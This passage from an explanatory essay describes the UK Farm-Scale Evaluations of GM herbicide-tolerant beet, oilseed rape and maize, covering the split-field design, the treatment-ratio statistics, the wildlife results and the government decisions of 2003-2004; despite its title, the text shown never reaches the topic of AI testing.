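# The UK Farm-Scale Evaluations of GM crops as a precedent for testing AI before deployment

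## Why Britain tested GM crops on working farms, and how the experiment worked

The Farm-Scale Evaluations (FSEs) were a field experiment in which British scientists compared genetically modified (GM) crops with conventional ones on working farms, before any British farmer grew the GM crops commercially. The government paid for the science, and the main fieldwork ran from 2000 to 2003. The scientists tested only whether the new crops, together with the weedkillers farmers would use on them, would leave less wildlife in the fields. After the results came out, the government opposed GM beet and oilseed rape as managed in the trials and approved GM maize in principle, but no farmer grew that maize commercially.

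All the modified crops in the experiment were GM herbicide-tolerant (GMHT), meaning they carried an added gene that let them survive a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills most kinds of plant. The beet tolerated glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, and the maize and oilseed rape tolerated glufosinate ammonium, which Aventis sold as Liberty, according to UK Parliament's *GM Farm Trials*, a briefing note of September 2000. A farmer cannot use such a herbicide on an ordinary crop after the seedlings come up, because it would kill them along with the weeds. A GMHT crop lets the farmer wait to see what weeds appear, then spray the crop and weeds together.

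### Why the herbicide mattered more than the gene

Small-plot comparisons in Britain and abroad had found that the tolerance trait by itself had very small or negligible ecological effects, according to G. R. Squire, an ecologist at the Scottish Crop Research Institute and a senior member of the trial team (Squire, in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*). Ecologists worried more about the crop combined with its herbicide. Farmers applied most conventional herbicides around sowing time, which killed the first weeds, but later seedlings grew up under the crop and shed seed before harvest. A herbicide that farmers could spray late, on large weeds in a well-grown crop, would reach these later weeds too.

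The surviving weeds mattered because British fields had few left. Farmers had switched from spring-sown to autumn-sown cereals in the 1970s and had begun using more and stronger herbicides. By the late 1990s, many plants and animals of arable land were in decline. Beet, maize and oilseed rape are "break" crops, which farmers grow between cereals, and Squire thought they were probably the last general chance for broadleaved weeds to replenish themselves. Insects eat the weeds, and farmland birds eat the insects and the seeds. The Independent reported that staff at English Nature, the government's statutory adviser on wildlife, feared "green concrete", their phrase for a field where nothing lived except the crop.

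### From a call for a ban to an experiment

In February 1998 an MP asked in Parliament about English Nature's representations for a three-year ban on these crops. A minister replied that the agency had raised various concerns when commenting on particular applications, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of debates. By July English Nature was openly calling for a three-year moratorium. The seed and farming industry's umbrella group, the Supply Chain Initiative on Modified Agricultural Crops (SCIMAC), objected that English Nature had no new evidence and questioned the agency's impartiality (Farmers Weekly, *SCIMAC questions English Natures role*, 1998). In October industry leaders also rejected a voluntary pause, and a European Commission spokesman warned of a breach of European law (Farmers Weekly, *GM crop moratorium looks unlikely*, 1998). That month two ministers, Michael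 Meacher and Jeff Rooker, announced that farm-scale evaluations would begin the following spring (edie, *Possible impact on wildlife revealed by GM crops paper*).

Britain still had to decide whether GM crops could be released commercially while the experiment ran. The industry had by then offered to delay commercial release for twelve months. English Nature's chair, Barbara Young, called that too short because the research would take three to four years. In *GM is a problem for science, not politics*, Young (1999) wrote that her agency did not want a blanket ban on GM crops, but wanted no commercial release of herbicide-tolerant or insect-resistant ones until regulators had the results. She warned that the new varieties could let farmers "eliminate wildlife in crops", which they had not been able to do before. Official advice was divided, however. Young noted that a week earlier the Advisory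 Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the statutory adviser on releasing GM organisms, had recommended approving a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape.

The government never accepted the moratorium. Lord Donoughue told the Lords in May 1999 that ministers could protect the environment without one, and pointed to the new trials (Hansard (1999)). In November 1999 the government secured much the same result through a voluntary agreement. SCIMAC promised that there would be no widespread planting for the general market until the FSEs were complete, and that the companies would seek no direct commercial benefit from the trial plantings, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001). Any other field-scale planting of the same crops needed the approval of the trials' steering committee.

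The industry's promise mattered most for maize, because the government had little other power to delay commercial growing of that crop until the results were in. The maize already had Europe-wide approval for cultivation, and that approval placed no conditions on how farmers grew it or disposed of it, as Meacher explained in Hansard (2001). The beet and the oilseed rape had only research consents, which required the companies to destroy the crop at harvest.

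### Who ran the trials and who paid

The Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, Rothamsted Research and the Scottish Crop Research Institute, all publicly funded, won the research contract as a consortium and began work in April 1999. A Scientific Steering Committee oversaw their methods and analysis. Its members came from the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, English Nature, the Game Conservancy Trust, the Morley Research Centre and Imperial College, according to edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year's UK trials*. Two of these organisations had warned about GM crops, and none of the members came from seed companies.

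The industry body SCIMAC drew up the list of farms from which the scientists chose, and its member companies made the arrangements with farmers and supplied, managed and disposed of the crops. Squire recalled that the researchers kept the results from both the civil servants and the heads of the three institutes until publication. The papers went through the steering committee and then a journal's peer review.

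Meacher told Parliament in June 2003 that the ecological studies cost the government £5.9 million over four years for all four crops (Hansard (2003)), a third more than the £4.4 million he had quoted in March 2000 (Hansard (2000)). The companies paid the remaining costs, but he had no figures for them (Hansard (2002)), so the total cost is unknown.

### The split field

The team tested the null hypothesis that managing GMHT crops has the same effect on the abundance and diversity of arable plants and invertebrates as managing comparable conventional crops. Firbank, Heard and colleagues (2003), in *An introduction to the Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, described the project as an investigation of crop management more than of genetic modification. Management here meant the herbicides a farmer uses on a crop, with their doses and timing.

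The experiment covered four crops: beet (both sugar and fodder), maize, spring oilseed rape and winter oilseed rape. For each crop, the team wanted 60 to 75 fields over three years, spread across Britain and across more and less intensive farms. In this split-field design, the team divided every field in two and chose at random which half would get the GMHT variety. The two halves share their weather, most of their soil and their history of weeds, so comparing them cancels out much of the variation between farms. The random choice guarded against farmers putting the new crop, knowingly or not, on the half with fewer weeds. The committee had considered using pairs of whole fields but chose half-fields for the 2000 season. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003) gave three reasons in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*: suitable fields were limited, the study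 focused on herbicide management, and half-fields reduced both the variability and the work of sampling.

Commercial farmers then grew both halves as if for sale. On the GMHT half they followed the industry's guidelines. On the conventional half the protocol left the choice of herbicide to the farmers, who aimed at "cost-effective" weed control by their usual methods. This half represented existing practice and was the comparator for the GMHT half. The design gave up some control for realism. The experiment measured what farmers would probably do with each crop under the advice of the day, so its results depended on that advice and on the conventional herbicides then in use.

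Researchers sampled at fixed points, mainly along transects, which were 32-metre lines running from the field edge into the crop. Each half-field had up to twelve. Before sowing, the researchers took soil samples to count the seedbank, the living weed seeds in the ground. They counted and identified weed seedlings before and after spraying, weighed the vegetation at crop maturity, and measured the seed rain, the seed that weeds shed during the season. They used separate protocols for slugs, snails, ground beetles, spiders, bees, butterflies, caterpillars and springtails. They collected small animals on the ground with a suction sampler, taking five ten-second samples at each of two distances along three transects, twice a year. They continued some weed counts into the following crops to see whether the effects of one year's spraying carried over.

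Published totals for the number of fields disagree. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* (Bohan, Caron-Lormier and colleagues, 2011), which reused the suction samples, covers 266 fields: 68 of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape. *The contribution of spatial mass effects to plant diversity in arable fields* gives 296, and *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* gives 187. In 2001 Meacher had told Parliament to expect 278 sites. Some of the gap can be explained. Meacher's figure was a forecast. The 187 leaves out winter oilseed rape and has 13 fewer maize fields than the 266, probably because that analysis needed several kinds of count from the same field. The 296 may include fields that the researchers sowed but could not use. Comparing the totals therefore requires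 knowing which crops each one covers and whether it refers to fields sown or fields analysed.

### From two counts to a result

The main measure was the treatment ratio, R: the count in the GMHT half divided by the count in the conventional half, averaged over fields on a logarithmic scale. An R of 1 means no difference. Bohan and colleagues set out the calculation for a single field. Take each count C, add 1 so that a zero does no harm, and take the logarithm:

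L = log₁₀(C + 1)

Subtract the conventional value from the GMHT value to get a difference d, and turn it back into a ratio with R = 10^d.

Suppose a researcher finds 99 beetles in the conventional half and 49 in the GMHT half. The two logarithms are 2.00 and 1.70, d is −0.30, and R is 0.50, so the GMHT half has half as many beetles. To combine fields, the analyst averages the values of d and converts the average into a ratio. Logarithms make a halving and a doubling equal and opposite, so one field with R = 0.5 and another with R = 2 average out at 1. The plain average of the two ratios is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest an increase.

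An average below 1 could still be due to chance, since no two halves of a field are identical. The team checked this with a paired randomisation test. If the two regimes have the same effect, the label "GMHT" on one half is arbitrary, because chance decided which half got it. A computer swaps the labels at random within each field, recalculates the average d, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the regimes have the same effect. If five fields all have fewer beetles in the GMHT half, two of the 32 possible ways to assign the labels give a result as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is about 0.06. With ten such fields, it is 0.002.

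That arithmetic is also why the trials had to be large. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size when the effect is real. An experiment with low power may find "no significant difference" only because it was too small to detect one, so that result is a poor basis for calling a crop harmless. The team treated a difference of more than 50% as important, which corresponds to an R below 0.67 or above 1.5. Rothery, Clark and Perry (2003) concluded from their power analysis in *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* that about 60 fields per crop would be enough to detect ecologically significant differences. No single percentage describes the power of the whole experiment, because power depends on how much the counts of each organism vary from field to field. Detecting an effect on a common weed takes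 fewer fields than detecting the same effect on a scarce, patchily distributed beetle.

The evidence supports the trials' statistical design, though campaigners attacked it. Squire remembered opponents at public meetings who would begin "I'm no statistician but", and fellow scientists who had picked up the idea that the statistics were weak. Perry and colleagues compared the trials with 82 similar earlier field experiments and found that the spring crops had more than three times the replication of any of them. Later analyses, cited in *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, found that the trials had more than enough statistical power.

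### Damage, impure seed and leftover plants

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Soil Association, which certifies most British organic food, wanted the trials stopped, mainly because pollen from the fields could spread modified genes. Twenty-eight Greenpeace volunteers cut down about a sixth of a maize trial in Norfolk in July 1999, and a jury later acquitted them. In the summer of 2000, activists counted nine of the 24 farm-scale sites of spring oilseed rape and maize as damaged or destroyed within three weeks (Earth First! Action Update's *Another One Bites The Dust* (2000)).

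The steering committee asked for 25 sites per crop in 2000 so that the experiment could lose some to vandalism or to seed that failed to germinate. Squire judged that the damage destroyed very little data and came nowhere near compromising the replication. He was defending his own project, but the official record for the last full year supports his judgement. Of 104 fields sown between autumn 2001 and spring 2002, protesters' damage ended work on two, both of maize, and the weather apparently ended work on one more (Hansard (2002)). Where damage was partial, the researchers kept measuring. The farmers fared worse, and some suffered attacks on themselves or their property.

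Impure seed was more embarrassing because the suppliers were at fault. In 2000 the one Scottish site received conventional oilseed rape from a batch that contained some GM seed (Hansard (2000)). In August 2002 Aventis told the government that up to 2.8% of the GM oilseed rape seed in its trials carried an extra gene for resistance to the antibiotics neomycin and kanamycin (Scoop's *Antibiotic Genes Found In Aventis GM Rape Trials* (2002)). ACRE advised that this posed no risk to human health. The environment department, Defra, still called it a "very serious breach" of the regulations, and the impure seed had been sown in trial fields since 1999, according to The Independent's *Ministers suspend GM crop-testing*. Defra halted the autumn sowing until independent tests had cleared the next batch, according to its press release, reposted by Fustis (2002) as *Purity of seed confirmed for last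 round of GM crop trials*.

Squire thought these impurities would have a very minor ecological effect and saw no logical reason to abandon the experiment. His argument is persuasive for the comparison of herbicide regimes, since all the Aventis seed tolerated glufosinate and farmers could spray it as planned. But the episode reflected badly on companies' ability to keep track of what they were planting, because three years passed before anyone reported the extra gene.

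The trials also left GM oilseed rape in the fields after they ended, although they were meant to precede any commercial release. Oilseed rape sheds seed that survives in the soil and comes up as "volunteer" plants in later crops. In mid-2003 Defra asked the scientists whether farmers could safely sow ordinary oilseed rape on former trial fields, two years after the GM crop. The team reviewed the data, ran thousands of simulations and advised against it. A crop of oilseed rape has roughly 100 plants per square metre, so a field could have no more than about one GM volunteer in every two square metres to meet a proposed European limit of 0.5% impurity. Many sites were unlikely to meet that limit, and nobody could predict which would. Defra asked the companies and the farmers not to sow oilseed rape that year.

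### What the trials left out

The researchers did not measure yield, so they could show how a regime affected wildlife but could not weigh that effect against the food or income a farmer gained. Critics complained about this and other gaps after publication. Squire replied that the team had measured what was important for assessing these crops in Britain at the time.

The experiment also did not count birds as an outcome, although birds were a large part of the reason for holding it. Birds feed over many fields, so counting them on half of one field would show little about their numbers. The team instead measured weeds, seeds and insects as food for birds, and the British Trust for Ornithology studied birds and mammals in a related project. Concluding that less seed would lead to fewer skylarks requires a further inference.

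Gene flow, the movement of genes by pollen into other crops or wild relatives, was also left to separate studies, some of which used the trial fields. One of them, Defra's *Factors affecting cross pollination of oilseed rape growing under UK conditions* (2008), measured cross-pollination between fields up to five kilometres apart. It found that this was widespread but mostly too rare to reach the 0.9% threshold for GM labelling by itself, except within about 50 metres of a large source field. The FSEs therefore did not address the main objection of campaigners who regarded any such transfer as irreversible pollution.

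Critics also objected to the comparator, because the conventional half of each field represented intensive farming and no organic fields took part. Each field grew a GMHT crop for only one season, but a farmer who adopted the technology might grow such crops two or three times in a four-year rotation, and small losses could add up. Supporters of the technology argued instead that farmers could adjust their practice to make room for weeds or farm less intensively elsewhere in the rotation. Squire replied that no experiment of this kind could test that claim, and that recent history gave little reason to expect farmers to do so voluntarily.

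## Beet and oilseed rape: less wildlife, and a refusal

In October 2003 the team published its results for the three spring-sown crops in *Philosophical Transactions*, a Royal Society journal. In both beet and spring oilseed rape, the GMHT halves had far fewer weeds than the conventional halves by the end of the season, and fewer of some insects that depend on weeds.

### Weedy early, clean late

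Weeds come up in a flush that begins just after sowing and slows as the crop develops. Early sprays on the conventional half of each field killed weeds at the peak of this flush, while the GMHT half was still unsprayed and so was weedier at first. Once farmers had sprayed the conventional beet, its weeds were about a fifth as dense as those in the GMHT beet (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003, *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*).

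Farmers then sprayed the GMHT halves, and the difference reversed. The broad-spectrum herbicides killed the later weeds that the conventional sprays had missed. Squire explained that any weeds that survived or came up even later were smaller at harvest and shed little or no seed.

Weed biomass and seed rain in the GMHT halves were between a third and a sixth of the conventional figures. This is a treatment ratio R of roughly 0.33 to 0.17, well below the team's threshold of 0.67 for an important loss. A later review, *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity*, misreports these figures as reductions *by* a third to a sixth, which would be a much smaller effect. The seedbank was only about 20% below the conventional level, since most of the seed in the soil came from earlier years. Weed diversity hardly changed, except briefly after spraying.

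### Fewer bees and butterflies, more springtails

In *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant and conventional spring crops*, Haughton, Champion and colleagues (2003) reported that most broad groups of insects and spiders did not respond to the change of herbicide. The exceptions, which were consistent with the changes in the weeds, were fewer butterflies in GMHT beet and spring rape, and fewer bees and true bugs in GMHT beet. In its summary of the beet results, The Nature Institute, an American research group, reports 25 to 50% fewer bees and butterflies, probably because fewer weeds were in flower. In a companion paper of the same title, Brooks, Bohan and colleagues (2003) reported catching fewer ground-living beetles that eat weed seeds in both GMHT crops.

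Springtails, tiny animals that feed on decaying matter, did better under the GMHT regime. Their numbers in GMHT beet were 50% higher in August, most likely because glyphosate had left a mass of large weeds to rot.

Bees and butterflies can fly between the two halves of a field, so the counts measured where they chose to feed. A butterfly missing from the GMHT half may have gone to the weedier half. Haughton and colleagues warned that fewer visits might not mean smaller populations, because the effect on populations would depend on whether the insects lost food over a large area.

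The choice of crop also affected invertebrate numbers more than the choice of herbicide regime did. Hawes and colleagues (2003) found in *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* that the numbers in each invertebrate group differed by up to ten times between beet, maize and rape, while switching to GMHT management generally changed them by less than a factor of two. Squire called the ecological effects small beside many other pressures on farmland, "but by no means negligible".

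### ACRE's advice and the government's decision

The government's statutory adviser, ACRE, took written evidence for a month after publication and received 68 submissions. It then held open meetings in London and Edinburgh, where members questioned the researchers and other invited speakers. On 13 January 2004, ACRE advised that growing GMHT beet or spring rape as in the trials *would* harm arable weed populations, compared with growing the conventional crop, and that harm to animals further up the food chain, such as farmland birds, was *likely* (reproduced in SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results*, 2004). This difference in wording matches the evidence, because the researchers had measured the weeds but could only infer the effect on birds.

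ACRE stressed that its conclusions applied only to the management regime in the trials. Other regimes might have different effects, and farmers might have workable ways to offset the harm. According to the same release, English Nature advised against commercialising these two crops.

On 9 March 2004 the Environment Secretary, Margaret Beckett, told the Commons that Britain would oppose the commercial growing of these two crops anywhere in the EU under "the management regime tested" in the trials (Hansard, 2004). EU member states decided together which GM crops farmers could grow, so this was a commitment to argue against approval in Europe, not a national ban. Beckett said there was no scientific case for either a blanket ban on GM or a blanket approval. British farming also lost little from the refusal, since a government study of costs and benefits had concluded that the GM crops then available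 offered farmers only small gains.

### What later results added

When ministers made their decision, they had only early figures for the seedbank and no results for winter oilseed rape. The full results for both came out in 2005 and can be used to check the decision.

After the trial year, farmers sowed both halves of each field with non-GM crops of their choice, and the researchers went back for two more springs to take soil from the same spots and count the weed seedlings that came up. Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks*, which first appeared online in September 2005, reported these averages, in seeds per square metre:

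| Crop | Time of sampling | Conventional half | GMHT half | R | 95% interval for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | Before sowing | 1,996 | 1,779 | 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.05 |
| Beet | One year after | 2,367 | 1,861 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.92 |
| Beet | Two years after | 1,980 | 1,872 | 0.95 | 0.81 to 1.11 |
| Spring rape | Before sowing | 2,065 | 2,050 | 0.99 | 0.77 to 1.28 |
| Spring rape | One year after | 3,070 | 2,399 | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
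| Spring rape | Two years after | 2,884 | 2,302 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.95 |

For beet after one year, R is 1,861 / 2,367 = 0.79, a shortfall of 21%. The interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. When the whole interval is below 1, as it is here, chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Between the first and second samples, the soil seedbank grew by about 19% in the conventional beet halves. It still grew in the GMHT halves, but only by about 5%. The GMHT regime prevented most of the replenishment that a break crop normally brings.

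By the second year the difference in beet had nearly gone and was no longer statistically significant. Firbank and colleagues could not say why. It may have been chance, since the intervals for the two years overlap. Alternatively, weeds in the fuller seedbank may have crowded one another and multiplied more slowly, which would let the GM half of the field catch up. Chickweed recovered, but redshank, another broad-leaved weed, was still at half its level in the conventional crop.

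The starting figures also weaken the evidence on beet a little. Before sowing, the field halves due to be planted with GMHT beet already had 11% less seed, presumably by chance. Dividing the later ratio by the earlier one (0.79 / 0.89) gives 0.89, so allowing for the different start would cut the first-year effect roughly in half. This correction is rough because the starting difference was not significant and the two samples did not cover exactly the same fields. It does not change the much larger effect on seed rain.

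The evidence on spring rape is cleaner. The two halves started level, but a gap of about a fifth opened after one season and was still there a year later. The gap came from broad-leaved weeds, for which R was 0.70 and then 0.73. Grasses showed no clear difference.

A fifth is less than the 50% difference that the team had treated as important, but farmers grow break crops repeatedly. If each GMHT rape crop cut the seedbank by 20% relative to conventional cropping, and nothing closed the gap between crops, the seedbank after three such crops would be 51% of the conventional level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Firbank and colleagues expected the gap to widen with each rotation if farmers kept managing the crops the same way. Nobody measured whether it did, and the beet figures show that a gap can close.

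Winter oilseed rape was by far the most common break crop in Britain, and its results were more mixed. *Effects on weed and invertebrate abundance and diversity of herbicide management* (Bohan and colleagues, 2005) found little difference in total weed numbers, because two large effects cancelled out. Broad-leaved weeds produced about a third as much seed in the GMHT halves as in the conventional halves, while grass weeds produced almost five times as much. Bohan told Farmers Weekly that glufosinate, which farmers applied late, controlled grasses less well than the much earlier conventional sprays.

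Bees and butterflies feed at the flowers of broad-leaved weeds, and both were scarcer in the GMHT halves in July. The change of regime would have looked harmless in a simple count of weeds. The shift in the weeds lasted at least two more years.

ACRE had said that its advice on spring rape did not necessarily extend to the winter crop, but the new results supported a general position against GM rape. The later evidence strengthened the case against GMHT rape as farmers had grown it in the trials, and made the long-term harm from GMHT beet less certain.

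### Could farmers spray the crop differently?

The refusal applied to "the management regime tested", so the companies could still propose another spraying programme for the same beet and produce evidence that it left more wildlife. Researchers were already working on one. May and colleagues (2005) reported in *Management of genetically modified herbicide tolerant sugar beet* that GMHT beet could be better for wildlife than conventional beet, with no loss of yield.

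The benefit depended on when farmers sprayed. Spraying early and then stopping let later weeds set seed, which raised the weed seedbank and left more food for birds in autumn. Spraying later instead left the early weeds standing, which helped insects and nesting birds early in the season. Conventional herbicides did not give beet growers the same flexibility, because they work best on small weeds.

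Freckleton, Stephens and colleagues (2004), in *Amelioration of biodiversity impacts of genetically modified crops*, doubted that delayed spraying would help for long. They reviewed when different weeds grow and flower, and modelled how the weed populations would change. Farmers generally did not delay spraying long enough for the weeds to set seed, so many species would benefit insects in spring but leave no offspring. Stopping spraying earlier looked more promising because it could sustain a population of late-emerging weeds.

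Both groups saw promise in leaving the late weeds alone, and disagreed mainly about what delaying spraying could achieve. Getting farmers to do it was the harder problem, because a grower with a cheap spray that works on large weeds would have to forgo it for the sake of birds that bring in no income. A regulator could make the gentler spraying programme a condition of the crop's approval, but someone would then have to check what farmers sprayed and when.

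Meanwhile, American farmers began growing glyphosate-tolerant sugar beet commercially in 2008, according to The Nature Institute.

### Herbicides or genetic modification?

British headlines in October 2003 were mostly against GM. This dismayed many biotechnologists, and 114 scientists signed a letter to the prime minister deploring the coverage. In December nine food and agricultural scientists, eight of them at American universities, published a sharper criticism, arguing that the trials had answered the wrong questions and were not really about GM crops.

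They mainly argued that weed control caused the differences, and that an organic farmer who hoed thoroughly would remove just as much bird food. They said the researchers should have tested whether genetic modification itself did harm by comparing two herbicide-tolerant oilseed rapes, one GM and one conventionally bred, each with and without the same herbicide. They expected the GM and non-GM plants to hardly differ and the unsprayed plots to have the most weeds. If Britain wanted more weeds in its fields, the government could require farmers to use less herbicide or tell them which crops to grow.

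Nobody in the trials disagreed about the cause. The researchers had set out to test herbicide management, and Squire wrote that their measurements confirmed that this management, "rather than the GM-ness of the crops", affected the food web. Walgate reported in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that the steering committee's chair, Chris Pollock, pointed out on the day of publication that breeders could make herbicide-tolerant crops without genetic modification. ACRE expected that trials of conventionally bred tolerant crops would have given similar results.

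The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that the trials proved genetic modification harms wildlife, but it is a weak criticism of the experiment. Ministers had to decide whether to let farmers use a crop and its herbicide together, and farmers would buy the seed in order to use the herbicide. The matched comparison would mostly have repeated what small-plot studies had already found about the trait, and ministers would have learned little from it about what would happen to farmland.

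The critics had a stronger case about birds. The researchers had not counted birds, and the critics said nobody had proved that weeds and the insects living on them were the main influence on bird numbers. They added that the crops covered less than 15% of British farmland in any year. Squire answered that the team had traced the link from the crop to the animals that eat weeds, and on to their predators. That link makes an effect on birds plausible but doesn't show its size. Gibbons and colleagues, whom The Nature Institute quotes, later examined the weed seeds that birds eat and concluded in 2006 that GMHT beet "would markedly reduce important food resources" for seed-eating farmland birds. Because this was evidence about food rather than bird numbers, it supported a claim only about as strong as ACRE's "likely".

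### One rule for GM crops, another for the rest

If herbicides did the damage, it was odd to examine only the GM crops that came with them. Beckett raised this in the statement that announced the refusal. She told MPs that the best and worst results for the environment both came from conventional crops, yet the government had "nothing like the influence" over those that it had over GM crops.

She did not name the two, but they were probably conventional oilseed rape and conventional maize. The seedbank figures show how much the choice of crop could matter. A year after GMHT spring rape, the soil held 2,399 weed seeds per square metre, slightly more than the 2,367 after *conventional* beet. The crops grew in different fields, so the comparison is rough. But a farmer who switched from conventional rape to conventional beet might have done as much harm as one who switched to GMHT rape, and would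 have needed no environmental approval.

ACRE took up the problem in *Managing the Footprint of Agriculture* (2007). Under the EU's Directive 2001/18, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop had to assess the direct and indirect effects of growing and managing it. Nobody had to do the same for a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop or a new way of farming. British farmers had moved from spring to winter sowing, and from cutting hay to making silage, without any such assessment, although field studies found that such changes could affect the environment at least as much as GM crops did.

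ACRE also criticised the directive for making regulators judge a GM crop only against its non-GM counterpart and count only its risks. For GMHT beet, they could not weigh the loss of weeds and insects against possible benefits, such as lower carbon emissions from making, transporting and spraying less herbicide.

This inconsistency does not make the decision on beet wrong. A farmer choosing between GMHT and conventional beet would be growing beet either way, so conventional beet is the right baseline for measuring the new crop's effects. Switching to GMHT beet would still mean fewer weeds, even if some other crop is worse for wildlife. The inconsistency is a better argument for examining other changes in farming than for approving the GM crops.

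That was roughly what ACRE proposed. It wanted a "comparative sustainability assessment" for all novel crops and practices. This would score each one against current farming on ten criteria, counting benefits as well as risks. Where necessary, farmers would try a new crop or practice on a limited scale before it spread. ACRE insisted that this would not relax the rules on GM. It also warned regulators to choose the comparator carefully, so that they did not reject a new crop while keeping an established one that did more damage.

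## Maize: a favourable result, a disputed comparison and a crop never sold

Maize gave the opposite result, with more weeds and weed seeds in the GMHT halves than in the conventional halves, and more bees and butterflies at certain times of year, according to the UK Parliament briefing note *GM crops in the UK* (2004). Connor (2004), in *Benefits to biodiversity are 'reduced but not eliminated'*, put weeds, seeds and invertebrates all at two or three times the conventional level. That is probably too high for the invertebrates, because Hawes and colleagues had found that the change of herbicide generally altered their numbers by less than a factor of two.

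Some of the extra seed was still in the soil two years later. Firbank and colleagues reported these averages for maize, in seeds per square metre:

| Time of sampling | Fields | Conventional half | GMHT half | R | 95% interval for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sowing | 57 | 2,266 | 2,519 | 1.11 | 0.97 to 1.28 |
| One year after | 47 | 2,386 | 2,935 | 1.23 | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| Two years after | 44 | 2,029 | 2,711 | 1.33 | 1.06 to 1.68 |

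As with beet, the two halves started with different amounts of weed seed, but this time the GMHT half had more, by 11%. Dividing the later GMHT-to-conventional ratios by the initial one gives 1.11 after one year and 1.20 after two, so the adjusted gain is only about half the raw one, though the adjustment is as rough as it was for beet. The problem is clearest in redshank, which was 2.64 times as common in the GMHT halves after a year but had already been 1.74 times as common before sowing. The seedbank figures support a modest gain for weeds and show no sign of the losses seen in oilseed rape.

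### The weedkiller on the conventional half

Maize seedlings compete badly with British weeds, and most growers protected them with atrazine, a persistent herbicide that clears the ground while the crop gets started. About three-quarters of the farmers in the trials used it on their conventional half. But the EU was already withdrawing atrazine and two other triazine herbicides, simazine and cyanazine. The environment minister, Elliot Morley, told MPs that the reason was atrazine's persistence and its effect on groundwater, not its effect on wildlife (Hansard (2004)).

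The withdrawal of atrazine threatened the maize result because R is the GMHT weed count divided by the conventional count. If the GMHT half of a field has 100 weeds and the atrazine half has 40, R is 2.5. If the farmer then switches to a milder herbicide that leaves 100 weeds in the conventional half, R falls to 1, although the GMHT half has not changed.

A month after the results came out, Michael Meacher, a backbencher who had helped set up the trials as a minister, asked for separate figures from the fields without atrazine, which he put at 17% of the total. Morley replied that the published papers contained no such figures and that the researchers were considering such an analysis (Hansard (2003)).

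ACRE therefore gave its advice on maize in January 2004 without knowing how much of the benefit depended on atrazine. It concluded that growing GMHT maize as in the trials would not harm the environment compared with conventional maize. It also advised the government to restrict growers to the regime used in the trials, commission more work on the withdrawal of atrazine, and arrange monitoring of how farmers managed conventional maize until the GMHT maize's European consent expired in 2006. English Nature agreed that the maize could go on sale subject to conditions, according to SeedQuest.

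### Forecasting a field without atrazine

*Nature* published the extra analysis on 5 March 2004. Kirby (2004), in *GM crop go-ahead 'irresponsible'*, reported that Joe Perry of Rothamsted Research led it and that the other scientists also came from the trial consortium. They grouped the maize fields in the original trial data by what the farmer had sprayed on the conventional half, and when.

The fullest account of the numbers comes from two hostile critics, Saunders and Ho (2004), in *Bogus Comparison in GM Maize Trial*. In 16 fields the farmer applied a triazine before the plants emerged, and in 24 only afterwards. Farmers used no triazine in just four fields.

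Atrazine sprayed before the weeds came up left far fewer weeds than any other treatment. Perry's team expected the ban to end that kind of weed control, so they set the 16 fields aside. They pooled the other 28 to forecast what conventional maize would look like without triazines. Connor reported that, on this forecast, GMHT maize fields would have about 1.5 times as much wildlife as conventional ones. The team concluded that the ban would reduce the benefit of GMHT maize but not remove it.

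Perry said on the radio that about a third of the benefit would remain, whereas Connor described the new figure as about a third less than the old one. The two statements are compatible because Perry was describing the GMHT half's surplus over the conventional half, and Connor was describing the ratio between them. At 2.5 times, the middle of the original range of two to three, the GMHT half has 150% more than the conventional half. At 1.5 times it has 50% more, which is a third of the original surplus.

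Saunders and Ho criticised the pooling of fields, because 24 of the 28 used to represent a future without triazines had been sprayed with a triazine. They called the conclusion "simply bogus" and suspected that the team had avoided using the four triazine-free fields alone because those showed no significant difference from the GM maize.

A more ordinary explanation is that four fields are too few for a useful significance test. Even if the GMHT half had more weeds in all four, the randomisation test could not give a p-value below 0.125 (two of the 16 possible ways to assign the labels). The result was therefore bound to be non-significant, and it would not have shown ministers whether the benefit survived.

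The critics were right, however, that the forecast assumed the pooled fields were representative of future weed control. The four triazine-free fields had more weeds than Perry's team predicted for conventional maize after the ban. If most farmers came to manage their maize the way those four fields were managed, the GMHT crop's advantage would be smaller than 1.5 times and might disappear. The team acknowledged that the result depended on this assumption, and on farmers continuing to manage the GMHT crop as they had in the trials.

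The error could also go the other way. Morley expected another pre-emergence herbicide to replace atrazine. If it worked nearly as well, conventional maize fields would have almost as few weeds as before, and the GMHT crop would keep more of its advantage.

Researchers randomly assigned the GMHT crop to one half of each field, but the farmers chose their own conventional herbicides. Farmers with weedy fields may well have chosen differently from those with clean fields, so comparing fields grouped by herbicide gives weaker evidence than comparing the two halves of each field. The reanalysis was a reasonable forecast from data collected for another purpose. It indicated that GMHT maize was unlikely to be much worse for weeds than conventional maize grown with the replacement herbicides, which was the question for a regulator looking for harm. It gave only weak support for the claim that GMHT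 maize would be better for weeds.

### MPs call for the maize to be tested again

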